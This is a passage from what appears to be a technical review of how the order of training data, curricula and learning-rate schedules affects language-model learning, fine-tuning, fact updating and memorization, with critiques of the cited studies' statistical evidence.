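Samples were ordered by one of three simple word-based scores: the age at which people learn the words, word frequency, or verb variety. Verb variety is the number of different verbs in a sample divided by the square root of the total number of verbs, so a sample with 100 verbs scores 4 if 40 of them are different and 1 if only 10 are. Samples with higher scores tended to have a higher loss in trained models, with correlations of 0.62 for age, 0.73 for word frequency and 0.76 for verb variety. Low-scoring text was easier for the models, though not always in the everyday sense. The word-frequency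 order began with the rarest words, because code and tables contain few words from the English frequency list, and language models predict code well. High-scoring text included junk such as keyword lists and verb dictionaries.

To compare how training progressed under each order, Elgaar and Amiri computed 14 statistics from the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a hidden Markov model to them. This model assumes that a run passes through a few unobserved phases, each with its own typical values of the statistics. With five phases, the 14-million-parameter runs went through the same sequence in all four orders and differed mainly in how long they stayed in each phase. Fitting one model to all the orders at once favors phases that they share, so the result is evidence only against large differences between orders, and only for the smallest language model.

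Sorting could still make training steadier by reducing gradient noise. If a share ρ of the text is hard, the variance of the gradient in a shuffled stream is

σ² = (1 − ρ)v_easy + ρv_hard + ρ(1 − ρ)‖μ_easy − μ_hard‖²

where v is the variance within each kind of text and μ is its average gradient. The last term arises because the two kinds of text pull the weights in different directions. If v_easy = 1, v_hard = 3, the squared distance between the averages is 4 and half the text is hard, the shuffled variance is 3 throughout. A sorted run starts at 1 and ends at 3, so it avoids noise early on but not at the end. Elgaar and Amiri did not measure these variances directly. Their evidence is the gradient noise scale, which was higher under random shuffling in the smaller models.

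Random shuffling also affected the output head, the final matrix that turns an internal vector of r numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a small model, r is too small to represent all the patterns in text, and late in training a few directions can come to dominate the matrix. Elgaar and Amiri tracked this with

H = Σ pᵢ log(r pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the matrix's strength along direction i (its singular value) as a share of the total. H is 0 when all r directions are equally strong and log r when only one is left. In models of up to 160 million parameters, H rose sharply late in training under random shuffling but not under the sorted orders. At 410 million the orders hardly differed, and Elgaar and Amiri do not treat the billion-parameter runs as evidence of a lasting advantage.

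The benefit may have shrunk because larger models have more capacity, or because they were further from learning all they could. The experiment can't separate these explanations because all the models trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 300 for the largest.

Accuracy on the question type that gained most from the verb-variety order shows a similar decline with size:

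| Parameters | Random | Verb variety | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 42.4% | 54.6% | +12.2 |
| 31 million | 55.5% | 74.2% | +18.7 |
| 70 million | 63.9% | 77.5% | +13.6 |
| 160 million | 75.0% | 76.2% | +1.2 |
| 410 million | 83.7% | 82.2% | −1.5 |

Elgaar and Amiri selected this test because its differences were large, so the figures probably overstate the typical effect. They also reversed the verb-variety order for one 31-million-parameter model. The reversed run had lower average accuracy on eight benchmarks through most of training, and the late advantage over random shuffling disappeared. Its output head still remained well below the random run's level of saturation, so some of the protection against saturation came with sorting in either direction.

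Neither result shows that difficulty was the cause, because the mix of sources changed along with difficulty. GitHub code had a low average loss and low scores on all three measures, while general web pages had a high loss and high scores for frequency and verb variety. To test difficulty more cleanly, Elgaar and Amiri propose sorting within each source or matching the mix of sources at every point in training.

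Zhang and colleagues tried several curricula on larger models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and reported more efficient training, but their runs were shorter, at 10 and 20 billion tokens. Curricula have not been reliable on very small training sets either. In the first BabyLM Challenge, a 2023 competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, many teams tried curricula. The organizers judged most of these attempts unsuccessful, although a few brought modest gains.

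### Difficulty scores in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for researchers to test many difficulty scores. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* fine-tuned three base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the same 20,000 mathematics problems for three epochs. It sorted the problems by each of ten scores, in ascending and descending order, and compared each result with one shuffled baseline per model.

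No order was best for every model and dataset. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 62.5% of the problems after training in shuffled order. Starting with the problems that needed the most reasoning steps raised this to 70.9%, and starting with those that needed the fewest lowered it to 60.4%. On MATH, a set of harder problems, Gemma 3 4B did best when training started with the problems that needed the fewest steps, solving 25.8%, compared with 21.7% for shuffled order and 19.5% when the problems with the most steps came first.

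The team also concluded that scores based on the model's surprise, confidence or uncertainty change only the speed of learning. Scores based on its success rate over repeated attempts, p, or the variability of that success, p(1 − p), change its final performance. The variability is highest for problems the model solves half the time and zero for those it always or never solves.

The evidence for this distinction is thin. The training-loss curves cover only 100 steps, while a full run takes about 470 even if all eight of the team's processors share the work. Training loss is also a poor guide when the data is sorted, because the program measures it on the problems the model is currently training on, and it can fall because those problems have become easier. Measuring loss on a fixed set of held-out problems would avoid this.

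The accuracy figures have a similar weakness. Each test used 512 problems, so at accuracy near 60%, the difference between two equally good models has a standard deviation of about 3 points if their errors are independent. The tables contain 300 comparisons with the baselines, and some should show large differences by chance. For Mistral 7B, 18 of the 20 sorted orders beat the baseline on ASDiv, an easier problem set. For most scores, both ascending and descending order beat it. On MATH, no sorted order beat the baseline, and one tied. If the baseline happened to do unusually badly on ASDiv and unusually well on MATH, this pattern would appear even if order had no effect. Mistral's reported results for two different scores, each in ascending order, are also identical on all five tests, which suggests a copying error.

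In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, Ding and Ye (2026) tried to explain why the best order depends on the task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on sudoku puzzles, artificial arithmetic problems called iGSM, and programming exercises. Each task had four or five difficulty levels. The mixed schedule in the table followed the curriculum but drew half of its examples at random.

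| Task | Test items | Easy first | Mixed | Random | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 1,000 | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 23.1% |
| iGSM | 200 | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 42.8% |
| Programming | 200 | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 61.9% |

Their explanation uses the agreement between gradients. Let gᵢ be the average gradient on difficulty level i. A small step on level j lowers the loss on level i by about ηgᵢᵀgⱼ, while a step on level i itself lowers it by ηgᵢᵀgᵢ. The ratio is what Ding and Ye call relative transfer:

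Re(i, j) = gᵢᵀgⱼ / gᵢᵀgᵢ

Suppose that the easy gradient is (1, 0) and the hard one is (2, 1). Then Re(easy, hard) = 2, so a step on hard examples helps the easy ones twice as much as a step on easy examples would. In the other direction the ratio is only 2/5. With these gradients, a curriculum can safely stop training on easy examples once it moves to hard ones. If Re(easy, hard) is near zero, training on hard examples does almost nothing to maintain the easier skills, and the schedule needs to replay easy examples.

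For sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles still helped with the easier ones, and the plain curriculum beat the other fixed schedules. Transfer was much weaker on the other two tasks, where schedules with random examples did better. The adaptive schedule in the last column estimates these ratios every 25 steps from eight examples per level and replays the levels that receive little transfer. It also beat the best fixed schedule on three larger models, usually by 2 to 6 points and in one case by 20.8.

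The differences in score are less certain than the explanation for them. The programming test has 200 items, so random order's 2.5-point lead over the mixed schedule is a difference of five exercises. The 4.1-point gap between easy-first and random order on sudoku is easier to distinguish from chance, since that test has 1,000 puzzles. Ding and Ye report one score per condition, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

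*Fine-Grained Data Ordering Improves Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also adapts the order to the model. The method scores each example by its relevance to the model and reschedules the data every epoch. The paper reports an average improvement of 2.4% over its baselines, in both continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Because this figure averages over several baselines, it doesn't isolate the effect of order.

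### Random curricula as controls

A staged curriculum orders examples by difficulty and also divides training into blocks, and some methods update other parts of the training setup between blocks. A random curriculum keeps the blocks but assigns examples to them at random, so any advantage the sorted curriculum has over it comes from the sorting.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, included such a control with five seeds per method. They trained Llama 3 8B on about 64,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They scored each prompt's difficulty by the spread in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) across ten sampled responses, and each pair by how far apart a judge rated its two answers. They then divided the pairs into a three-by-three grid based on these scores and moved through it diagonally, from simple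 prompts with clear preferences to complex prompts with close ones.

Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that a model judge marks out of 10, had standard deviations across seeds of between 0.04 and 0.06.

| Training | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| Standard preference optimization | 8.15 |
| Random curriculum | 8.08 |
| Sorted by prompt complexity only | 8.12 |
| Sorted by clarity of preference only | 8.28 |
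| Best fixed path through the grid | 8.48 |
| Self-paced path | 8.52 |

The staged training did not help by itself, since the random curriculum scored slightly below standard training. The best sorted path beat it by 0.40 points, several times the variation between seeds. The advantage also held on a second dataset and with a different model computing the clarity scores. Human raters preferred the sorted path's answers in 58.3% of comparisons and those of standard training in 27.0%. Li and colleagues chose the grid size and two other settings using MT-Bench itself, which probably inflates the best result a little, but every alternative they tried still scored at least 8.35. These results are much stronger evidence for an effect of order than a single run per condition would be.

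Random order did better than a curriculum in a study of code generation. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), Vijayakumar, Timofte and Ignatov fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs that define image classifiers. The curriculum began with example programs that closely resembled one another and moved to more varied ones. After every epoch, they had the model write 15 programs and multiplied the share that ran correctly by the best classifier's accuracy to get a score.

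Training on the same steps in one random order matched or exceeded the curriculum's best score at four of the five steps. At the remaining step, the curriculum scored 0.322 and the random order 0.258. This gap, like those in the other direction, equals one program, since each additional working program out of 15 raises the score by about 0.064. The random run was less steady, with one epoch in which none of its 15 programs worked and a lower average over all epochs at three of the five steps. Vijayakumar and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and one random order and one seed are too few to show that curricula are generally more stable.

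The curriculum also hurt performance at its most varied stage. Without automatic repairs to the programs, at most 7% of the curriculum model's output worked in any epoch, compared with 47% for the original model given the same prompts. Many of the failed programs omitted functions that the testing program required, which suggests that the model had forgotten them during the earlier stages. With repairs, both models reached 53%.

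### Late changes to the source mix

Elgaar and Amiri note in their survey of earlier work that the developers of Llama 3 changed the pretraining mix during the run. OLMo 2 drew more heavily on high-quality sources in its midtraining stage, and Olmo 3 extended this recipe. These orders put the data developers value most at the end. Midtraining may also include documents about the values a developer wants the model to have, but its main use has been to improve performance.

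Developers place such text late partly because it is scarce. FineMath, a filtered collection of mathematical web text, contains about 10 billion tokens in its most selective version, while a large pretraining run uses trillions. If that text were used only once and spread evenly through the run, it would make up less than 1% of each batch, and trillions of tokens of other text would follow its first appearance. At the end of the run, it can fill whole batches, and no later text weakens its effect.

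Research on data mixtures has mostly not addressed whether to change the mixture during a run. Data Mixing Laws predicts how a mixture of sources will perform when its proportions stay fixed throughout a run. Olmix revises the mixture as developers add new sources but leaves changes during a run to future work.

### How the learning rate decides which schedule wins

Learning rates usually fall toward the end of training, which is also where developers put their best data, so the best data moves the weights in smaller steps. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes more than 250 runs that vary the two schedules separately.

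The main model had 630 million parameters. The researchers first trained it on 200 billion tokens of general web text, then continued for another 21 billion tokens, of which FineMath supplied 10%, 25% or about 48%. They measured the final loss on mathematical text. In a two-stage schedule, the model reads only web text until a switching point, after which mathematics makes up a fixed share γ of each batch. If α is the overall share of mathematics and T the number of steps, the switch comes at step

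τ = T(1 − α/γ)

With α = 10%, a final stage of pure mathematics (γ = 100%) takes up the last tenth of the training steps, while one that is half mathematics (γ = 50%) takes up the last fifth. Both use the same mathematical text, and every schedule has the same total length.

The next table gives the average learning rate at which the model trains on that text, as a share of the peak rate. The values follow from the formula if the rate falls linearly to zero.

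| Mathematics in the final stage | Final stage | Rate falls over the whole period | Rate falls from the switch | Rate falls over the last 40% of the final stage | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Last 10% of steps | 5% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 50% | Last 20% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 20% | Last 50% | 25% | 50% | 80% | 100% |

When the learning rate fell over the whole continued period, a mixed final stage gave a lower mathematics loss than a pure one, as Kotha and Liang had found in an earlier study. Mixing introduces the mathematics sooner, while the learning rate is still high. In the table, the average rate for the mathematics rises from 5% to as much as 25% of the peak. When the researchers held the learning rate constant and changed nothing else, the ranking reversed, and pure mathematics at the end gave the lowest loss. Mixing no longer gave the mathematics larger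 steps, but it still gave later web text more time to weaken what the model had learned from the mathematics.

The reversal appeared at all three data budgets and in a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion parameters, which routes each token through eight of 64 small subnetworks in each layer. Replaying web text helped the models learn mathematics under the falling rate and had the opposite effect under the constant rate, so researchers who tested only one rate would miss the reversal.

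The researchers then varied when the decay began. In all 19 sets of runs, the best tested schedule kept the learning rate at its peak when the mathematics arrived and lowered it only over the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained mathematics. This schedule beat both a constant rate and a decay that began with the switch. A high rate makes better use of the new data, while a short decay at the end reduces the effect of gradient noise. The best decay period for the mixture-of-experts model stayed the same when the researchers replaced the mathematics with code.

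To explain the reversal, they analyzed a simplified model with a quadratic loss and three groups of weights. Both kinds of text affect the first group, only mathematics affects the second, and only web text affects the third. With a constant learning rate, the best schedule puts all the mathematics at the end. With a strong enough decay, that schedule can no longer be the best. Under further assumptions about curvature, and for long enough training, the best schedule starts with web text, moves to a mixture, and ends with pure mathematics.

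The choice also depends on how much the developer wants to preserve performance on web text, because a larger share of mathematics in the final stage generally raised the loss on web text under both the constant and the falling learning rate. The experiments measured loss in fairly small models, and lower loss on mathematical text does not guarantee better problem solving. The results are still relevant to pipelines such as Olmo 3's, where the learning rate falls to zero over the midtraining stage, because that timing was never the best one in these experiments.

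Difficulty curricula are also confounded with the learning rate. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* and Li and colleagues both used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls along half a cosine wave after a short warm-up. In a single sorted pass under such a schedule, ignoring the warm-up, the model trains on the first third of the data at an average of about 91% of the peak rate and on the last third at about 9%. If training repeats the sorted order in each of three epochs, the averages are about 61% and 39%. An easy-first curriculum therefore takes larger steps on easy examples than a hard-first curriculum does. A random curriculum does not control for this difference, because it pairs the falling rate with examples of every difficulty. Running each order at both a constant and a falling rate would show how much of the gain comes from the order itself.

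## How the sequence of training stages limits what a model learns later

When data comes last in training, no later text can weaken what the model learns from it. But late training can only build on what the model has already learned and how it stored that knowledge. Experiments with whole training stages show that longer fine-tuning closes some gaps left by early training, closes others only partly, and leaves some open no matter how long it lasts.

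### Facts a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city in six sentences, always in that order. The name appeared only in the first sentence. They also wrote six questions about each person, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"

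Researchers trained small language models from scratch on biographies of a group of people and on questions about half of them. They then tested the models on questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the training data. When the biographies and questions were mixed from the start, the model answered 86.6% of the test questions correctly. When the model trained on the biographies first and the questions afterward, it answered 9.7% correctly.

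The second model had memorized the biographies. Given the text up to an attribute, it correctly predicted the first token of that attribute more than 99% of the time. After full fine-tuning, it also gave nearly perfect answers about the people whose questions it trained on, but this accuracy did not carry over to the other people.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict each attribute from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. If the model had linked the employer to the person's name, the probe should have succeeded right after the name. The probe's accuracy for employers stayed at about 2% until the word just before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had learned to predict the employer from a passage that already contained the name, birth date, city, university and major, but a question supplies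 only the name. Birth dates always came right after the name, and the model got 33% of those questions right.

Changing the biographies solved the problem, with the same question training afterward.

| Biographies in pretraining | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five per person, different wording, same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
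| Five per person, different wording and random order | 96.6% |

When the wording and order vary, the name is the only reliable cue, so the model attaches each attribute to it. In that case, the probes found all six attributes right after the name.

More of the same training did not close the gap. Allen-Zhu and Li tried a model with 682 million parameters, up to 1,350 passes through the biographies, and many fine-tuning settings. One setting, LoRA, makes forgetting unlikely because it freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them, but it raised accuracy only slightly. All of these tests used the original biographies and more question training. A later stage of rewritten biographies might still repair the model by supplying the variety that the first stage lacked.

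The problem is less severe for ordinary language models, because web text describes well-known people in many ways. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. The mixed schedule was unlike ordinary pretraining because four out of five entries were questions. A higher share of questions gave better results. The model first learned the answers from the question entries and only later connected them with the biographies.

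Yang and Park's models, which never saw their two groups of cities together in pretraining, also failed to benefit from the missing statements afterward.

### Questions before documents

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tested a similar idea on real pretrained models, Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. They tried to teach the models facts from 256 Wikipedia articles about 2023 films, most of which were too recent for the models to know. They used another 1,720 film articles, with questions and answers, as practice material.

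The usual procedure trains on all the documents first and then on the practice questions. Pre-instruction-tuning trains on the practice questions first, so that the model has learned how people ask for facts before it trains on the new documents. The table shows the share of questions about the new films that the models answered exactly.

| Order of training | 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.5% | 17.2% |
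| New documents only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All documents, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice questions and documents mixed, then new documents | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| Practice questions, then both mixed, then new documents | 48.1% | Not reported |

Training on the practice questions alone before the new documents helped the smaller model very little, and it answered 28.6% of questions correctly. Adding the practice documents as a separate stage after the questions raised this only to 32.5%, because the model's accuracy on the practice questions fell from almost perfect to 30% while it trained on those documents. Mixing the practice questions and documents prevented this forgetting and produced most of the gain.

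More training at the end of the usual procedure did not help. The models already predicted the documents almost perfectly, so there was little loss left to reduce, and more than one pass through the questions usually lowered accuracy. To check whether the models were forgetting the new documents during question training, Jiang and colleagues mixed the documents back in at that stage. The 7B model scored 30.2% with them and 30.3% without them.

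Pre-instruction-tuning needed several passes to work well. With one pass through the practice material, the 7B model scored 33.3%, only 3 points above the usual procedure. Three passes gave 45.4% and ten gave 46.5%.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the order within the practice stage. When they grouped all the repetitions of each item together, putting the questions before their documents gave 38.2%, and putting them after gave 27.2%. When they spread the repetitions over three passes, the scores were closer, at 45.9% and 43.2%. With roughly 1,260 test questions, chance alone would produce differences of about 2 points, so only the first comparison is clear evidence that questions should come first. Even the best schedule gave a score well below the 72.2% that the 7B model reached when given the article.

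### Scarce domain data in pretraining

An organization with a small private dataset, such as legal filings or clinical notes, usually fine-tunes an existing general model on it. Specialized pretraining instead mixes the dataset into pretraining as a small share of the tokens, repeats it many times, and then fine-tunes on it. The researchers who proposed this method in March 2026 call the belief that fine-tuning alone is the cheapest way to adapt a model to such data the "finetuner's fallacy".

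The specialized models had 1 billion parameters and were pretrained on 200 billion tokens, up to 5% of which came from one of three specialist datasets. Each dataset had about 300 million tokens, so a 5% share repeated it about 33 times. The table compares these models with models pretrained only on general text, after both had been fine-tuned on the specialist data. The last column gives the share of the gap between the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter general-text models that the specialized model closed.

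| Specialist data | Reduction in test loss | Saving in pretraining tokens for equal loss | Gap to the larger model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

The reductions in loss are small, but accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by up to 6 percentage points. A small specialized model costs more to train than a larger model costs to fine-tune, but less to run. The researchers estimate that the savings cover the extra cost after about a trillion tokens of use.

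Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. Each model repeated the specialist data for as long as its test loss kept falling, but the loss began to rise after about five passes. During pretraining, the surrounding general text kept the model from overfitting, even after dozens of passes. Replay of general text during fine-tuning slowed overfitting, but a model that used 10% replay still did worse than a specialized model that used none. Early exposure also reduced forgetting of general knowledge.

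The benefit depends on the size of the specialist dataset. Repeating only 3 million or 30 million specialist tokens throughout a long pretraining run could make the final model worse. The 30-million-token set worked better when added only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining than when included from the start. The best share of specialist data also falls as pretraining gets longer. For music, it was 10% in runs shorter than 30 billion tokens and 2% in runs longer than 240 billion. The experiments do not isolate the effect of order, because the specialized models train on the specialist data many more times in total.

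### Reasoning data before fine-tuning

Developers usually teach a model to reason step by step after pretraining. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to start during pretraining. They pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. They added no reasoning data for one model. For the others, 20% of the tokens came from a small high-quality reasoning set, a large varied one, or both. They then gave every model supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

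The model pretrained with the small set of reasoning data averaged 37.3 across mathematics, science, code and instruction following. The model given the large set averaged 46.7, and the one given both averaged 51.0. The model pretrained without reasoning data reached 34.0, even with twice as much fine-tuning data. Akter and colleagues conclude that later training cannot make up for the missing early data.

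The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The baseline's reported score of 26.6 before the doubling appears to be an average over three fine-tuning datasets. On the high-quality dataset that the other models used, the baseline scored 29.9, so doubling the data closed about 4 of the 7.4 points between it and the weakest model with early reasoning data. In science the baseline had already caught up, scoring 40.7 against 40.0, and most of the remaining difference was in code.

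The experiment only doubled the data, so it doesn't show what four or eight times as much would do. Doubling also adds little compared with the roughly 200 billion reasoning tokens in the other models' pretraining. The 17-point gap to the best model is much harder to dismiss. A large gap remained after reinforcement learning, when the model with both reasoning sets averaged 56.7 on eight benchmarks and the baseline averaged 37.9.

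More fine-tuning data did not always help, and the quality of that data mattered more than the amount. For a model pretrained on the large varied set, doubling the same kind of data in fine-tuning left the average score at about 33 and lowered the mathematics score by 4.9 points.

### When more early training makes later learning harder

Early training can also make a network less accurate on new data after later training. Ash and Adams studied this in 2020 with warm starting, in which a network continues from weights already trained on part of the data instead of starting from new random weights. Their warm-started image classifiers fitted the full training set about as well as fresh networks but did worse on new images. Further training on the same data helps little once a network fits it. Shrinking the weights and adding some noise before the second stage recovered much of the lost accuracy.

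More pretraining can make a language model perform worse after fine-tuning, even though broad web text should prepare it for almost any later task. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Its performance had dropped to that of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

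The effect did not appear in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B's decline began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B came closer to that level, with 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. It is unclear whether the number of tokens per parameter determines where the decline begins.

The checkpoints came from a single run, so each had a different learning rate when it was saved. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters, each with its own training budget, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer, and so did fine-tuning at the same learning rate.

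A simplified model explains how this can happen. Suppose a two-layer linear network learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Let σₙ be the strength of the nth feature, d the number of dimensions and γ the size of the random noise that a later change adds to the weights. Learning the nth feature changes the loss after the noise by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ

Learning the feature lowers the loss by σₙ², but it also adds a direction in which noise can affect the output, which raises the loss by at least 2dγ²σₙ. If 2dγ² = 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by up to 3 overall, while learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by at least 0.06. Training eventually reaches features too weak to offset the added sensitivity to noise.

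More fine-tuning would probably not solve the problem, since larger changes to the weights do more damage. Springer and colleagues found that a lower fine-tuning learning rate can protect pretrained abilities, but the model may then learn the new task less well. A gentler transition between training stages helps more. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) fine-tuned the same OLMo-1B checkpoints while gradually moving from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss. This reduced the damage from overtraining and kept strong performance on the new task, as did replaying a fixed share of pretraining text throughout fine-tuning.

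How a model is pretrained may matter too. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the problem to sharpness, or high curvature of the loss, which increases as the learning rate falls during pretraining. In Springer and colleagues' small models, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, but longer runs were still more fragile, so the amount of training seems to matter as well. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes three changes to pretraining that make the model less sensitive to later updates. Over more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning experiments, each change improved the balance between learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

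Kwok and colleagues found that some longer-trained versions of BERT were less stable, and they found the same pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo checkpoints on grade-school mathematics. In the OLMo experiment, they measured how far copies of a model diverged, not how well the copies solved the problems.

### Chronological pretraining and the cost of updating facts

Some facts change after pretraining, as when a person takes a new job. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) tested whether the order of past facts affects how hard such updates are to learn. They added dates to Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, giving each of at least 25,000 invented people 1,000 records between 2000 and 2024. They trained some models on each person's records in chronological order and others on the same records shuffled.

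They then gave each model a new fact and trained a LoRA adapter until the new value became more probable than the old one. The chronological models needed 27% to 58% fewer steps than the shuffled models to overwrite a fact, and 29% to 54% fewer to add one about an unknown person. With dated records, the largest models (682 million parameters) needed a median of 54 steps to overwrite a fact after chronological training and 87.5 after shuffled training.

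Zhao and Zhu explain the difference with a formula for the number of steps,

N ≈ D₀ / (ηA‖g₀‖₁)

D₀ is the initial gap between the log probabilities of the old and new values, η is the learning rate, A is a constant fitted once for all the models, and ‖g₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient for the new fact before the update. The sum appears because the Adam optimizer's first step moves each weight by about η, whatever the size of its gradient, and so lowers the loss by about η‖g₀‖₁.

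For example, if the old value has a probability of 90% and the new one 0.01%, D₀ is about 9.1. Closing that gap takes about 51 steps at a speed of 0.18 per step, and 91 steps at 0.1.

The chronological models did not consistently start closer to the new facts, but their initial gradients were larger, especially in the middle layers. Predicted and observed steps had a correlation of 0.91 across the models, though the formula is less exact for individual pairs. For the smallest models with dated records, the gap was 1.03 times as large and the gradient 2.02 times as large after chronological training, which suggests about half as many steps, but the actual saving was 27%. The formula also does not explain why chronological training produces larger gradients.

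The chronological models took less compute to update, but they answered questions about earlier years poorly, though they did well on recent ones. One compromise was to shuffle the older records and keep only the recent ones in order. The resulting small model answered questions about both periods well, and its updates took 16% to 44% fewer steps than those of a model trained on the same records fully shuffled.

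Adding a late training stage to an existing model can produce a similar benefit. Zhao and Zhu continued training Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on shuffled older records and chronological recent ones. Its accuracy on current facts rose from 42% to 98%. Overwriting a fact took 1.8 times as many steps after training on the same records in shuffled order. Models without this extra stage can also learn new facts with more updating, since Zhao and Zhu continued every update until the new value overtook the old one.

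## Whether language models favor recent data and forget early data

Zhao and Zhu's models, which were trained on text in chronological order, showed a clear recency effect. Pretraining text is normally shuffled, which makes such an effect harder to see, and researchers who looked for one have reached opposite conclusions. They often measured different kinds of forgetting, since a model can forget the exact wording of a text, a fact in it, or the general style and statistics of its source.

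### How researchers measure each kind of forgetting

The strictest test of verbatim memory gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it continues the passage word for word. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023), which introduced the Pythia models, used a 32-token opening and counted the passage as memorized if the next 32 tokens all matched. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan et al., 2022) used a looser test, which measures the share of positions at which the model's most probable next token is the correct one.

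More sensitive tests look for any trace of a text, even if the model would never reproduce it. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, inserted artificial secrets, called canaries, into the training data. They then ranked each canary by its loss among a large set S of similar strings that could have been inserted instead. The score is

exposure = log₂|S| − log₂(rank)

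A canary that ranks first among 1,024 candidates has an exposure of 10, while one that ranks in the middle, as it would if the model had learned nothing, has an exposure of 1. By one definition, a model has forgotten an example after k further steps if an attack that tries to detect it succeeds no more often than a chosen rate.

To test whether a model remembers facts, researchers ask questions that do not require the original wording, such as where a person was born. To test whether it retains the statistics of a source, they measure its loss on new text from that source, or how often it favors one pattern over another, such as "he" over "she" after the name of an occupation. Measures of wording, facts and statistics can disagree. A model may forget how a news article was phrased but still answer questions about what it reported, or forget both but still write in the style of a newspaper.

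### Conflicting results on verbatim text

Biderman and colleagues set out to test whether models memorize late text more than early text. All Pythia models of a given type trained on the same data in the same published order, so the position of every sequence is known. The team tested the first 64 tokens of each sequence on the 12-billion-parameter model and counted the memorized sequences in each group of 512. If memorized sequences occur at the same average rate λ throughout training, the probability of finding n of them in a group is

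λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

which is the Poisson distribution. The counts fit it very well, both for the original Pile and for a version with near-duplicate documents removed. Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect on memorization, and that developers can't keep a model from memorizing sensitive text by placing it at the beginning or the end.

Jagielski and colleagues found that models gradually forget examples they no longer see in training. They trained a 110-million-parameter language model for one epoch on web text and inserted a single batch of 4,096 random canaries, with up to 100 copies of each. Exposure, a measure of memorization, rose to about 2 and fell back to the guessing level of 1 within 10,000 steps. They also put 20 copies of each canary into the data of a speech-recognition model, which went through that data many times, and removed them after 50,000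 steps. Exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the next 10,000 steps, and to about 2 after another 40,000. Forgetting was slower for examples that appeared more often or were harder to learn.

Tirumala and colleagues trained a model once on a batch of new text, then continued training it on its ordinary data. The share of tokens in that batch that the model predicted correctly dropped quickly at first, then leveled off at what they call the forgetting baseline. The baseline was higher in larger models, so they concluded that larger models forget less. In a 125-million-parameter model, the baseline hardly depended on whether the batch came at epoch 14, 39 or 63.

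The conclusion about model size is less certain than the shape of the curve. A model can predict the next token correctly without having trained on the passage, and larger models do this better. Their higher baseline could therefore partly reflect general language ability rather than memory. Jagielski and colleagues found that size had little effect on forgetting in image classifiers, possibly because even their smallest network was large enough to memorize a lot.

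### Differences in measurement that could reconcile them

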